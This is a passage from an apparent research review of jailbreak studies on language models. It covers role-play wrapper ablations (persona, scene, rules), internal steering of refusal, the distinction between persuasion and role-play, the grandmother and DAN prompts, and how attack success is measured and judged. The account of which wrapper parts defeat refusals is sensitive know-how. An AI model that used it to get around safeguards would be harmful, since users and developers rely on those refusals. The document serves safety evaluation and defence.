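Persona modulation changes the whole prompt at once, so it can't show which part of a wrapper matters. To find out, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) broke wrappers into their parts in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They wrote four wrappers, each with a different setting for the request: an academic analysis of threats, a military intelligence briefing, a red-team exercise (a practice attack on an organisation's own defences) and a historical case study. Each wrapper also gave the model a suitable profession, such as analyst or colonel.

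The requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench. For every harmful request, the researchers wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammar and kind of output. For example, if the forbidden request were to name the murderer in a novel, the counterpart might be to name the detective. They put both through the same wrappers so that any difference in the model's behaviour would come from the harmful aim rather than the subject or phrasing.

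They first compared plain harmful requests with fully wrapped ones, using 520 requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench. The table shows the share of requests each model refused, with the wrapped figures averaged over the four wrappers.

| Model | AdvBench, plain → wrapped | HarmBench, plain → wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% → 5.9% | 54.2% → 10.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% → 4.2% | 41.0% → 5.9% |
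| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5% → 5.7% | 49.5% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.4% → 0.0% | 69.8% → 0.0% |

In the Llama and Qwen runs, the plain requests came with a system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant, but the requests wrapped in role-play did not. Removing that message could explain some of the fall in refusals. Gemma does not accept system messages, so this difference did not affect its comparison, and its refusals also fell steeply.

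Gemma's starting refusal rates also look too low because of how refusals were detected. In this first comparison, the researchers searched for typical refusal phrases in the answers of three models, including Gemma. A model judge later classified Gemma's answers to 257 of the same AdvBench requests and marked 98.8% of the plain requests as refused, compared with 52.7% by phrase-matching. The phrase search probably missed many refusals, in which case the real fall was larger than the table shows.

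The main experiment used 257 pairs of requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, and treated the system message the same way throughout. The researchers included or left out the persona, the scene and the rules in all eight possible combinations, without changing the words of the parts that remained. A judge then sorted each answer into one of three groups. Harmful compliance meant concrete help towards a harmful goal, even if partial or preceded by a disclaimer. The other groups were refusals and answers that were neither, such as safe discussion or text that was off topic. These are the results for harmful requests, averaged over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the four wrappers and the two benchmarks:

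| Parts around the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scene | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Rules | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scene | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and rules | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scene and rules | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

Each part of the wrapper has a fairly small effect on its own. Adding the persona alone to a plain request raises harmful compliance by 3.7 percentage points, the scene alone by 5.4 and the rules alone by 12.5. The complete wrapper raises it by 66 points, compared with about 22 if the separate effects simply added up.

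Most of the increase in harmful compliance comes from adding the second part. With Qwen3 included in the average, adding the scene to the rules raised compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the rules to the scene raised it by 53.7. Adding a persona to both raised it by only 12.4 points. A persona has a larger effect when it is added earlier, and in the three-model table it adds 31 points to the scene alone and 24.5 to the rules alone. When the scene and the rules are both present, two-thirds of requests already get a harmful answer, which leaves less room for an increase. All four personas were respectable professionals, and a character bound by no rules, like DAN, might have had a larger effect.

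The rules seem to do more than discourage refusal. Models refuse prompts that combine a persona with a scene about as often as prompts that combine a scene with rules (23.6% and 23.7%), but the prompts with rules produce harmful answers 15 percentage points more often. Without rules, more of the answers are rambling or safe discussion. This is probably because the rules specify a kind of document, which a model that has stopped refusing then writes.

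The reliability of these numbers depends on the judge, and no human audited a representative sample of its decisions. The judge marked 9,302 of 58,496 answers as uncertain, including 8,001 that it had classed as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues recalculated each effect with every uncertain label, and every answer in the "neither" group, assigned in the way that would weaken the finding most. In that worst case, the effect of adding the scene would shrink from 38.4 points to 9.9, and the effect of adding the rules would shrink from 53.7 to 17.9. The persona's extra effect could change from a 12.4-point rise to a 26.5-point fall, so both its size and its direction are uncertain.

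### What happens inside the model

A model that answers a wrapped request may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it but not refused. To find out which, Chowdhury and colleagues examined the model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes for each input token.

They averaged these states separately over the harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, then subtracted one average from the other. Because the pairs match in topic and form, the difference should mostly reflect the harmful aim. They took this measurement both at the request itself and at the short marker that opens the model's reply, which is the last thing the model processes before it starts generating text.

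They then compared the harmful–harmless difference under role-play, *δ*, with the same difference for plain requests, *r*:

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

The top of the fraction measures how far *δ* points in the same direction as *r*, and the bottom scales the result by the strength of *r*. A score of 1 means that the original difference is fully present under role-play, and a score near 0 means that it has all but gone. (The researchers' version adds a tiny constant to the bottom to avoid dividing by zero.)

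For AdvBench requests where the wrapper overturned a refusal, scores in the later layers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 were between 0.75 and 0.80 at the request, but only between 0.09 and 0.14 at the start of the reply. The models still processed harmful and harmless requests differently as they read them, but little of that difference remained when the answer began. More of it remained when a model refused despite the wrapper, with scores of 0.26 to 0.30. The researchers call the weakening between request and reply "safety-relay attenuation".

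This fits *HARC*'s distinction between a pattern of activity that tracks harm and one that tracks refusal. It also suggests that role-play does not work by misinforming the model about what the request is. But the strong score at the request is less informative than it looks, because these models read from left to right, so rules that come after the request cannot alter the states there. The result is more meaningful for the persona and the scene, which come earlier and could have altered those states.

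So far this is only a correlation. A wrapper changes many things inside a model, and the fading difference could be a side effect unrelated to the refusal. To test this, Chowdhury and colleagues edited the model's internal states while keeping the prompt and settings the same. At the start of the reply, they added back the part of the harmful–harmless difference that role-play had removed, then let the model continue normally. The result counts as causal evidence because any change in the answer had to come from the edit.

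With the best settings, the edit made Llama refuse every request it had answered under role-play, for all four wrappers and both benchmarks. The researchers also made an opposite kind of edit, removing this difference from plain harmful requests, and models stopped refusing up to 96.8% of them. The states at the start of the reply therefore help determine whether the model refuses.

These results are best cases, because the researchers calculated the edits and chose their settings on the same requests they used to measure success. The repair was also unreliable on Qwen3, where it raised refusals of AdvBench requests by 99.2 points with the red-team wrapper but by only 0.2 points with the military one.

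In a stricter test, the researchers applied the edit to requests they had not used to calculate it. They started from prompts with a scene and rules, and shifted the internal states towards their average without the scene. Harmful compliance fell in all four models, by between 13.2 and 71.7 points, but refusals of the harmless counterparts rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The edit made these models more likely to refuse in general and did little to restore their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so using it as a defence would cause severe over-refusal.

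A narrower edit looked more selective. It replaced the output of three attention heads in Llama (components that carry information from one token to another) with what they had produced without the scene. This cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points and changed refusals of harmless requests by no more than 0.4 points. But the wrapper had already spoiled most answers to harmless requests, leaving only 14% useful before the edit, so the experiment couldn't show whether the edit preserves useful answers.

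All of these internal edits used models that answered immediately, because the researchers ran Qwen3 with its thinking mode off. When they repeated the behavioural test with thinking on, fully wrapped requests drew harmful answers 91.1% of the time on AdvBench and 87.9% on HarmBench, compared with 97.4% and 87.5% without thinking. Reasoning gave this model little or no protection, although the comparison is not exact because the thinking runs also had a larger limit on output length. The internal measurements in thinking mode were taken just before the reasoning trace began, so they can't show whether the model detected the harm again during the trace.

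All four models are also small. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative of the Llama model in the study, still refused 64.8% of AdvBench requests inside the red-team wrapper, while the 8B version refused 8.5%. Almost never refusing may be typical of small open models, and the study has no results for the leading commercial models.

### Where persuasion ends and role-play begins

The red-team exercise in this study's wrappers casts the model as an operator, which is role-play, but it also supplies a respectable purpose, since organisations run such exercises to protect themselves. The scene may work partly because it gives the model a reason to comply, as persuasion does. Chowdhury and colleagues list the PAP study among the sources of their motifs.

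Persuasion changes what the model is told about the person asking or the purpose of the request, whereas role-play changes who is speaking or what the text counts as, such as a speech in a play or a move in a game. Some prompts do both.

| A prompt for the ending of the novel | What it changes | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The user claims to be a teacher with essays to check | Who is asking and why | Persuasion |
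| The user claims to be a novelist who needs the ending for research | Who is asking and why | Persuasion |
| The user asks for a story in which two passengers discuss the last chapter | What the text counts as | Role-play |
| The user tells the model to be the murderer, boasting from prison | Who is speaking | Role-play |
| The user tells the model to be a scholar writing an encyclopedia entry | Who is speaking, with an implied purpose | Mostly role-play |
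| The user misses a grandmother who read mysteries aloud, and asks the model to tell the ending as she would | Who is speaking, and why the user asks | Both |

Whether a profession in a prompt counts as persuasion or role-play depends on who is said to hold it. A user who claims to be a chemist is making a statement about themselves, which may be true, while a user who tells the model that it is a chemist is giving it a role. The personas in the experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues are all roles given to the model, and *SoK* also treats an assigned job as a type of persona.

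Requests from novelists are harder to classify. A novelist who asks for facts to use in a book is giving a reason for a direct answer, which is persuasion, but one who asks for a finished scene in which a character states those facts is turning the answer into fiction, which is role-play. Prompts often combine the two, and then the label depends on which part had the effect. Franco lists a novelist writing a violent scene, a researcher studying coercion and a compliance team modelling fraud as examples of the "plausible professional framing" that worked on Claude Fable 5.1. The researcher and the compliance team are clear cases of persuasion, while the novelist could be either.

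The grandmother prompt in the table is a harmless version of a well-known jailbreak in which the user asks the model to play a late grandmother whose bedtime stories contained dangerous instructions. Zeng and colleagues classify it as an emotional appeal, which is partly right because the user's grief is a reason to be kind. But the prompt also has a persona and a scene, since the model speaks as the grandmother and presents the information as a bedtime story. To learn which mattered, someone would have to test the appeal to grief and the role-play separately.

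An assigned villain is the purest case of role-play. The user claims no credentials and offers no good purpose, and the villain usually has a bad one. If such a prompt works, it can't be because the model has been given an acceptable reason to help. (Whether villains draw more harmful answers than upright characters is a question about the morals of the persona, and a separate one.)

The distinction matters because the two attacks call for different checks. For persuasion, the check is whether the answer would be right if the user's claims were true. That doesn't apply to the murderer boasting from prison, because nobody is claiming that the model really is a murderer. A better check for role-play is whether the answer would have the same effect outside the fiction. A character who gives away the novel's ending still spoils it, and working instructions for a weapon still work when a character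 recites them.

For other kinds of harm, the fiction matters. A bigot's speech in a play can show readers what bigotry sounds like, but an assistant that gives the same speech in answer to a sincere question is expressing bigotry. This makes some of Shah and colleagues' results hard to judge, since their attack was especially good at producing sexist and xenophobic text in the voices of characters who held those views.

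A small experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues shows how much a model's response can depend on the kind of text requested. They gave 32 harmful requests to Llama, changing only the introductory line to ask for either help in carrying out an activity or an analysis of it. Llama refused every request for help but gave harmful answers to between 53% and 81% of the requests for analysis, depending on the wording. An analysis is a milder request, but the judge counted an answer as harmful only if it contained concrete help. The researchers chose the requests partly based on Llama's earlier answers, so these rates would not hold for harmful requests in general.

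Some evidence also suggests that a persona and a fictional frame work differently inside a model. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports attempts to block jailbreaks by strengthening the internal pattern linked to refusal. Attacks with a fictional frame but no persona still worked 16.5% of the time, while those with a persona worked at least 30% of the time, because the persona repeatedly shifted the model back towards compliance as it wrote its answer. In one set-up, also suppressing a second pattern linked to the persona cut the success rate from 38% to 17.5%. Suppressing the persona pattern alone left it at 79.5%.

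Two separate edits are needed mainly in language models with unusual designs. In transformers, the design behind nearly all well-known models, the persona and refusal patterns were aligned, not opposed. The result justifies looking for the same split in mainstream models but doesn't establish that one exists.

### How studies draw the line

Researchers disagree on the boundary between persuasion and role-play, and this affects what their success rates mean. Zeng and colleagues count several kinds of role-play separately in PAP, and each accounts for at most 10% of the prompts. These kinds include assigning a persona, building an imaginary world, and writing in the voice of an assumed character, which accounts for 9%. They give no combined total, which could be anywhere from 10% to 27% depending on how many prompts fell into more than one group.

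The prompts written in an assumed voice are persuasion by the definition above, since they misrepresent the user but don't change the model's role. Excluding them, the overlap is between 10% and 18%. Zeng and colleagues point out that some mixing is natural, since people who misrepresent themselves often take on a whole false character, and people who reframe a question may invent an imaginary case to do so.

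Elsewhere, the same paper draws this boundary much more loosely. It describes persona modulation as using priming and framing, two of its 40 persuasion techniques, and so as covering a small subset of what it studies. It also suggests that all jailbreaks may be a form of persuasion, because defences built against PAP stopped other attacks too. One of these defences, a model trained to reduce persuasive prompts to the bare request, also blocked every prompt built from hand-written templates that had worked on Claude 2, as well as the successful prompts from two automated methods.

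This is weak evidence for a common cause, because a tool that cuts a prompt down to its central question will remove a story as readily as an argument, even if the two work differently. The idea also defines "persuasion" very broadly. If a meaningless string of characters can persuade a model, calling an attack persuasive gives no information about how it works.

Franco includes role-play in two categories of attack. The study describes PAP as rewording requests with strategies such as authority, role-play and hypotheticals, although role-play is not one of the 40 techniques in the original list. Its success rate for persuasion may therefore include some role-play written for the particular request. The only role-play it lists as a separate method is DAN-style, an old template and one of the fixed transformations that almost never succeeded. The failure of these fixed templates doesn't show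 that role-play in general no longer works on these models.

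## What counts as a successful attack

Studies that define persuasion and role-play the same way can still measure success rates differently. One may count the prompts that worked, while another counts the harmful requests that eventually got an answer. They may also use different criteria for which answers are harmful.

### Three success rates

Suppose a tester asks a model for the endings of ten detective novels, ten times each. The model refuses 85 times. Six of the other 15 replies give away an ending, covering three different novels. The tester could report a success rate of 6% of attempts, 30% of novels, or 40% of the replies that weren't refusals.

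More generally, take $n$ requests with $k$ attempts at each. Let $s_{it}$ be 1 if the judge calls the reply to attempt $t$ at request $i$ harmful, and 0 otherwise. Let $a_{it}$ be 1 if that reply is anything other than a refusal. The share of attempts that succeed is:

$$R_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{k} s_{it}$$

The share of requests broken within $k$ tries counts each request once, however many of its attempts succeed:

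$$R_{k} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{t \le k} s_{it}$$

The share of successes among the prompts that the model answered at all leaves out the refusals:

$$R_{\text{answered}} = \frac{\sum_{i,t} s_{it}}{\sum_{i,t} a_{it}}$$

Papers often call both of the first two quantities "attack success rate". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name suggests a share of attacks, while most papers report a share of requests. Zeng and colleagues reported the share of prompts in their broad PAP scan of GPT-3.5 and the share of requests in their PAP test of five models. The rate among answered prompts is useful for studying the quality of answers, but it ignores refusals, so an attack that gets one answer in a thousand tries scores 100% if that answer is harmful.

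### How repeated attempts add up

If every attempt at a request has the same chance $p$ of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^{k}$$

If a prompt had a 3% chance of working on each attempt, an attacker who tried it 40 times would succeed at least once about 70% of the time (1 − 0.97<sup>40</sup> ≈ 0.70). The higher success rate comes entirely from repeating the same prompt.

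Comparisons between attacks can be meaningless when the attacks get different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 attempts at each request and the other had one. An attack that has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

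Repeating a harmful request can also succeed without any jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised AdvBench requests to Llama 2. Their strictest judge found no harmful answers when each request was tried once, but found at least one for half of the requests when each was tried 100 times. One of the researchers, who read the answers informally, put that figure at about 42%.

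Real attempts are not independent draws with equal chances, mainly because some requests are harder than others. Suppose 3% of attempts succeed across 100 requests. If every request has a 3% chance per attempt, 40 tries at each will succeed at least once on about 70 of them. But if the model always answers three of the requests and never answers the other 97, 40 tries at each will succeed on only three. Attempts at the same request may also resemble each other because one attacker model wrote them all, and in an adaptive attack each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

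In the PAP study, Zeng and colleagues allowed up to ten trials of 40 techniques, or 400 prompts per request, and reported breaking 92% of requests to GPT-4. If every prompt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of 0.63% would be enough to reach that rate. But their results don't fit a constant chance. After three trials, 12% of the requests were still unbroken. At a constant rate of success, ten trials would have left 0.12<sup>10/3</sup>, or about 0.1%, but 8% were left, which is four requests out of 50. Those four were probably much harder than the rest, and hundreds of extra prompts did not break them.

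### How judges decide

The simplest judge is keyword matching. A program searches each reply for stock phrases of refusal and records a success if it finds none. This method is repeatable and takes little compute, but it doesn't check whether the reply contains anything harmful.

Most recent studies use a model as the judge. It reads the request and the reply and gives a verdict or a score, and the researchers set a threshold for success. For PAP, only the top score of 5 counted. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a judge that also rates how useful the reply is:

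$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the reply is, and the researchers rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1. An empty answer therefore scores zero, like a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes, so a reply rated 3 on both scales needs one more point on either to count as a success.

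A panel of judges, who may be people or models, decides by majority vote or unanimous agreement. Franco's tests of Anthropic's models used a panel of five. Panels remove mistakes that only one judge makes, but not mistakes that the judges share.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with five categories, in a method called FJAR. For the detective novel, the categories would work like this:

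- **Rejective:** the model declines to reveal the ending.
- **Irrelevant:** it describes the ending of a different book.
- **Unhelpful:** it explains that the detective exposes the culprit, but not who the culprit is.
- **Incorrect:** it names the wrong person.
- **Successful:** it names the murderer and explains how the case was solved.

The FJAR judge compares each reply with a reference that lists what a full answer must cover. Liu and colleagues tested it on five attacks against four models, using 200 AdvBench requests. Five graduate students judged the same replies by majority vote. The table averages each judge's reported success rates. DeepInception, shown separately, is the closest of the five attacks to pure role-play because it is a fixed template that places the request inside nested layers of fiction.

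| Judge | All five attacks | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 11.1% | 8.8% |
| Keyword matching | 70.0% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | 38.6% | 27.1% |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 35.9% | 28.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 21.1% | 18.3% |
| FJAR | 9.7% | 6.9% |

The GPT-4 judge overstated success by 27 percentage points on average. It uses the same scoring method as the judge in the PAP studies, so PAP's success rates may also be too high, although counting only the top score would have reduced the problem. Souly and colleagues still found PAP among the most effective of 37 jailbreaks under their own stricter scoring, so that judge doesn't fully explain PAP's success.

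FJAR's close match with the students is less impressive than it looks because the team that defined the five categories also recruited the students, who probably applied a similarly strict idea of success. Other researchers define success differently. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers counted faulty instructions as harmful if the model was trying to comply, whereas FJAR would classify them as incorrect and count the attack as a failure.

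Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six other judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, agreed with the human labels most often, 92.3% of the time on one set and 95.2% on the other. StrongREJECT came second on both. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark, which gives one overall verdict, reached 85.5% on the second set, where a judge that called every reply a failure would have scored 78%. About a third of the replies that the JailbreakBench judge counted as successes there were failures according to the human labels. Breaking the decision into parts seems to help, though the team that designed JADES also built one of the two sets.

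### Two opposite errors

A judge can count a reply as harmful just because it sounds willing. A model asked for the ending of the novel might begin "Of course, here is how it ends!" and then write three paragraphs about why people enjoy mysteries. Keyword matching would count this as a success, even though the reply doesn't reveal the ending.

Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme gap between scoring methods when they translated requests into languages with little training data. Keyword matching counted 96.0% of these attacks as successful, while a model following the StrongREJECT rubric counted 2.7%. For 31 of the 50 requests they put to the open model Vicuna, the final reply only translated the request back into English.

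The opposite error is to miss a reply that refuses but then gives the requested information. The model might say "I'm sorry, I can't reveal endings," and add that readers are always shocked to learn it was the gardener. A keyword search would count this as a refusal because of the apology. This may have happened with PAP on Vicuna, where keyword matching reported success on 92% of requests and the rubric judge on 100%. For four requests, all five replies contained a refusal phrase, but the rubric judge counted at least one of them as a success. Nobody labelled these replies by hand, so the rubric judge could also have been too generous. Apologies can sway model judges too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

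A judge may also miss harm presented as fiction. Nguyen and colleagues' third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences between replies, recorded no successes for DeepInception on any of three models, while the rubric judge recorded successes for 37.3% of requests.

False successes distort results more when an attack makes many attempts, because the attacker needs only one success. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a test in which two judges scored the same 12 million replies from a small open model. One judge counted 4.4% as harmful, the other counted 0.3%, and both counted only 0.12%. On the 20 hardest requests, nearly all the successes recorded by the more lenient judge were false, and they made up about 1.4% of replies. With independent errors at that rate, 400 attempts would produce at least one false success 99.6% of the time, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

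PAP's judge must have been fairly reliable at recognizing plain refusals. Claude 1 and Claude 2 each received 6,000 persuasive prompts over three trials, and the judge gave none of their replies the top score. If false successes inflated PAP's results on other models, they probably came from vague or off-topic answers.

Human labels show how large the problem can get. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examines 6,642 replies that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had called harmful. Human labellers agreed on only 1,437 of them. One of the attacks sent up to 10,000 prompts per request, so real successes were rare among its replies. When that is so, even a good judge can find more false successes than real ones. If 10 of 1,000 replies are harmful and a judge wrongly flags 5.8% of the rest, the rate for JADES on one of Mu's sets, it will report about 57 false successes. (Plain refusals are easy to recognise,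 so the number would be lower if most of the replies were refusals.)

### When disguise spoils the answer

An attack can get past a refusal and still fail to get what the attacker wanted. One reason is that the disguise can change the request. In *The Plot Twist*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how often an attack produced an unsafe answer, and how often the answer was both unsafe and relevant to the original request. Against BAGEL, an open model that handles text and images, an automated rewriting method called ReNeLLM scored 86.54% on the first measure and 20.0% on the second, so more than three-quarters of its unsafe answers were off topic. Liu and colleagues observed that this happens because ReNeLLM can change what is being requested, for example from stealing sensitive information to ordinary theft.

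Disguising a request can also make the answer less useful. In the FJAR results, attacks commonly failed because the reply was unhelpful. The model focused mostly on the surrounding material, such as a story or a coding task, and dealt with the actual request briefly and vaguely. More elaborate disguises led to far fewer refusals but only slightly more real successes.

A third possibility is that a jailbreak may make the model perform worse. Souly and colleagues tested this on Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained away its refusals. Since Dolphin would answer even without a jailbreak, any drop in its scores had to reflect worse answers. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

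Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more exactly by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless maths or biology questions, attacked them, and checked whether the resulting answers were correct. If $B$ is the original model's accuracy and $U$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers under attack, the tax is:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{B - U}{B}$$

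Llama 3.1 70B normally got 93.9% of a set of grade-school maths problems right. PAIR, an adaptive attack whose attacker model uses emotional manipulation, fictional scenes and role-play, reduced this accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. A simple instruction that cancelled the order to refuse caused no loss, so PAIR itself caused the drop. The loss of accuracy had no clear relation to how often an attack got past the refusals.

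### Do stronger models lose less?

Nikolić and colleagues found a similar tax for most attacks on Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which suggested that greater ability didn't reduce the tax. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite when they studied more capable models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, they applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% with maximum reasoning.

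Much of this improvement came from ciphers, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used. Weaker models often failed to decode the question, so they couldn't answer it. The loss from role-play and other jailbreaks without ciphers fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and stayed below 10% in stronger models. This suggests that staying in character does not impair a capable model much.

Some loss remained on harder tasks. Across all models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that mainly needed recall. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals lost 40%.

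The two studies also used different kinds of attack. Zhu and colleagues used templates, and those without a cipher mostly left the question unchanged, whereas PAIR's attacker model rewrites the prompt. A more capable target can answer well despite a distracting template, but it can't recover a detail that the attacker model has removed. Persuasive rewording may therefore continue to make answers worse even as role-play templates do so less.

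### Comparing persuasion with role-play fairly

Nguyen and colleagues ran PAP and DeepInception on the same 50 requests. Each cell shows the share of requests on which PAP succeeded, followed by the share for DeepInception.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 26% / 48% | 92% / 78% | 68% / 72% |
| Trained classifier | 0% / 0% | 18% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 22% / 30% | 100% / 32% | 36% / 50% |

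PAP had five tries at each request and DeepInception had one, so these results don't show that persuasion beats role-play on Vicuna and loses to it on the other two models. When the researchers gave DeepInception five tries on Vicuna, its success rate under the rubric rose from 32% to 66%, which halved PAP's lead. DeepInception also went from trailing another attack by 32 points to leading it by 50, although that attack had been cut from five separate searches to one.

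A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of tries and report the results for one try as well as for many. It would also repeat the plain requests equally often, to show how much of each method's success comes from repetition alone.

Persuasion and role-play should start from the same requests, and the judge should score each reply against the original wording. Otherwise persuasion could gain an advantage by asking for something milder. The requests also need to be clearly harmful and different from each other. Souly and colleagues found that about 5% of AdvBench's requests ask for bomb-making instructions, so an attack that works on that subject counts as successful many times.

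The attacker model should be the same too. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, a model wrote PAP's prompts for each request, while DeepInception used one fixed template, so any difference between their results could come from this tailoring. A better test would have one attacker model write both the persuasive prompts and the role-play wrappers, with the same instructions about keeping the request intact. It should also try several versions of each, because *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) shows, for two other attacks, that even the best single version fails on requests where other versions succeed.

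Using one judge for both methods is necessary but not sufficient, because the judge may make different mistakes on arguments and on stories. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the success rate that a study should expect to report:

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Suppose both methods truly succeed half the time. If the judge flags 76% of harmful role-play replies and 16% of harmless ones, the measured success rate for role-play will be 46%. If the figures for persuasion are 90% and 30%, its measured rate will be 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, but persuasion appears 14 points stronger. To detect this error, researchers would need people to label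 a separate sample of replies from each method. The judge should also be independent of the attack, but in Nguyen and colleagues' test the same model wrote the PAP prompts and applied the rubric.

Finally, the target model needs the same settings for randomness and reasoning throughout, and the same system message. Most runs of Chowdhury and colleagues' first comparison of plain and wrapped requests did not keep the system message the same.

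## Whether reasoning makes refusals more reliable

The argument that reasoning makes a model safer is that working through a request in its reasoning trace lets the model detect the harmful aim behind a persuasive reason or a fictional scene, then apply its rules and refuse. More reasoning should therefore mean fewer successful attacks.

When the user who claims to be a teacher asks for the ending of the detective novel, a model that answers without reasoning might go along with the claim. A model that reasons first could notice that it can't check the claim and that the developer's rule makes no exception for teachers.

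This works only if reasoning improves recognition without weakening what comes after it. Let $r$ be the chance that a model recognises the harm in an attack, $a$ the chance that it refuses once it has done so, and $b$ the chance that it refuses anyway when it has not. Then:

$$P(\text{refuse}) = r\,a + (1 - r)\,b$$

Suppose a model without reasoning recognises 70% of attacks and refuses only those. With reasoning, it recognises 95%, but in a third of those cases its reasoning leads it to answer anyway. It then refuses only about 63% of attacks, despite being much better at recognising them. An attack success rate counts all answered attacks together, so it does not distinguish between failing to recognise harm and recognising it but answering anyway.

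### The case from deliberative alignment

In deliberative alignment, OpenAI teaches a model the text of its safety rules and aims to train it both to recognize harmful requests and to refuse them. OpenAI attributes earlier failures to models' lack of time to think and to the way they learned the rules. Developers used written rules to label examples of good and bad replies, and the model had to infer the rules from the labels instead of learning their text.

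OpenAI compared o1, which it trained this way, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The tests included jailbreak prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark and harmless requests from XSTest, a benchmark of questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The harmless requests matter because a model that refused everything would also resist every jailbreak. The o1 models balanced refusing the jailbreaks with answering the harmless requests better than the other models did.

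But o1 differed from GPT-4o both in reasoning before it answered and in having learned the rules themselves, so the comparison suggests that the combination helps without showing how much the reasoning contributed. The speaker in *Paradigms and Robustness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presented the o1 results as evidence that models become much more robust when they can think. The speaker also warned that more reasoning doesn't fix every attack, for instance when the safety policy is ambiguous on an edge case. Attackers who use persuasion often aim for such cases by claiming a purpose that might be legitimate.

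OpenAI's recent jailbreak results are strong, but they are not evidence for the effect of reasoning. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeats the general claim that reasoning helps its models resist attempts to bypass safety rules. However, GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both reason, so the addition of reasoning cannot explain the improvement from one to the other. OpenAI credits new robustness training, in which attacker models generate some of the training data. To check that the training generalised, the company took half the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacker model that had played no part in training. (These tests also favour GPT-6 Astra somewhat, because the attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models.)

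Company safety scores may also come from models that are reasoning very little. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company ran all the safety evaluations for that release at the lowest reasoning settings, to match most usage. Such scores can't show whether longer reasoning would help.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested a version of the method on small open models. They trained six "student" models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on reasoning traces from larger "teacher" models.

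The student models learned to reason about safety, but their refusals were inconsistent. The researchers sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt and found that many prompts that got an unsafe reply on a single try got safe replies more than half the time. This inconsistency is a serious weakness when an attacker can send the same prompt again.

In these lapses, the student seems to revert to how it behaved before safety training. For each reply, Pathmanathan and Huang compared the student's internal state with that of the same model before the training. The two states tended to be more alike when the reply was unsafe. Choosing the one of the eight replies with the least similar states reduced attack success rates on three benchmarks by an average of 28% to 35% relative to their original level. It also lowered scores on maths and general knowledge by about 8% and 11%, respectively.

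A model can learn to reason soundly about safety rules by copying a stronger model, and still not always refuse when its reasoning says it should. This result may not carry over to OpenAI's own models, which are far larger and were trained on traces from OpenAI's own reasoning models.

### Three pairs of models

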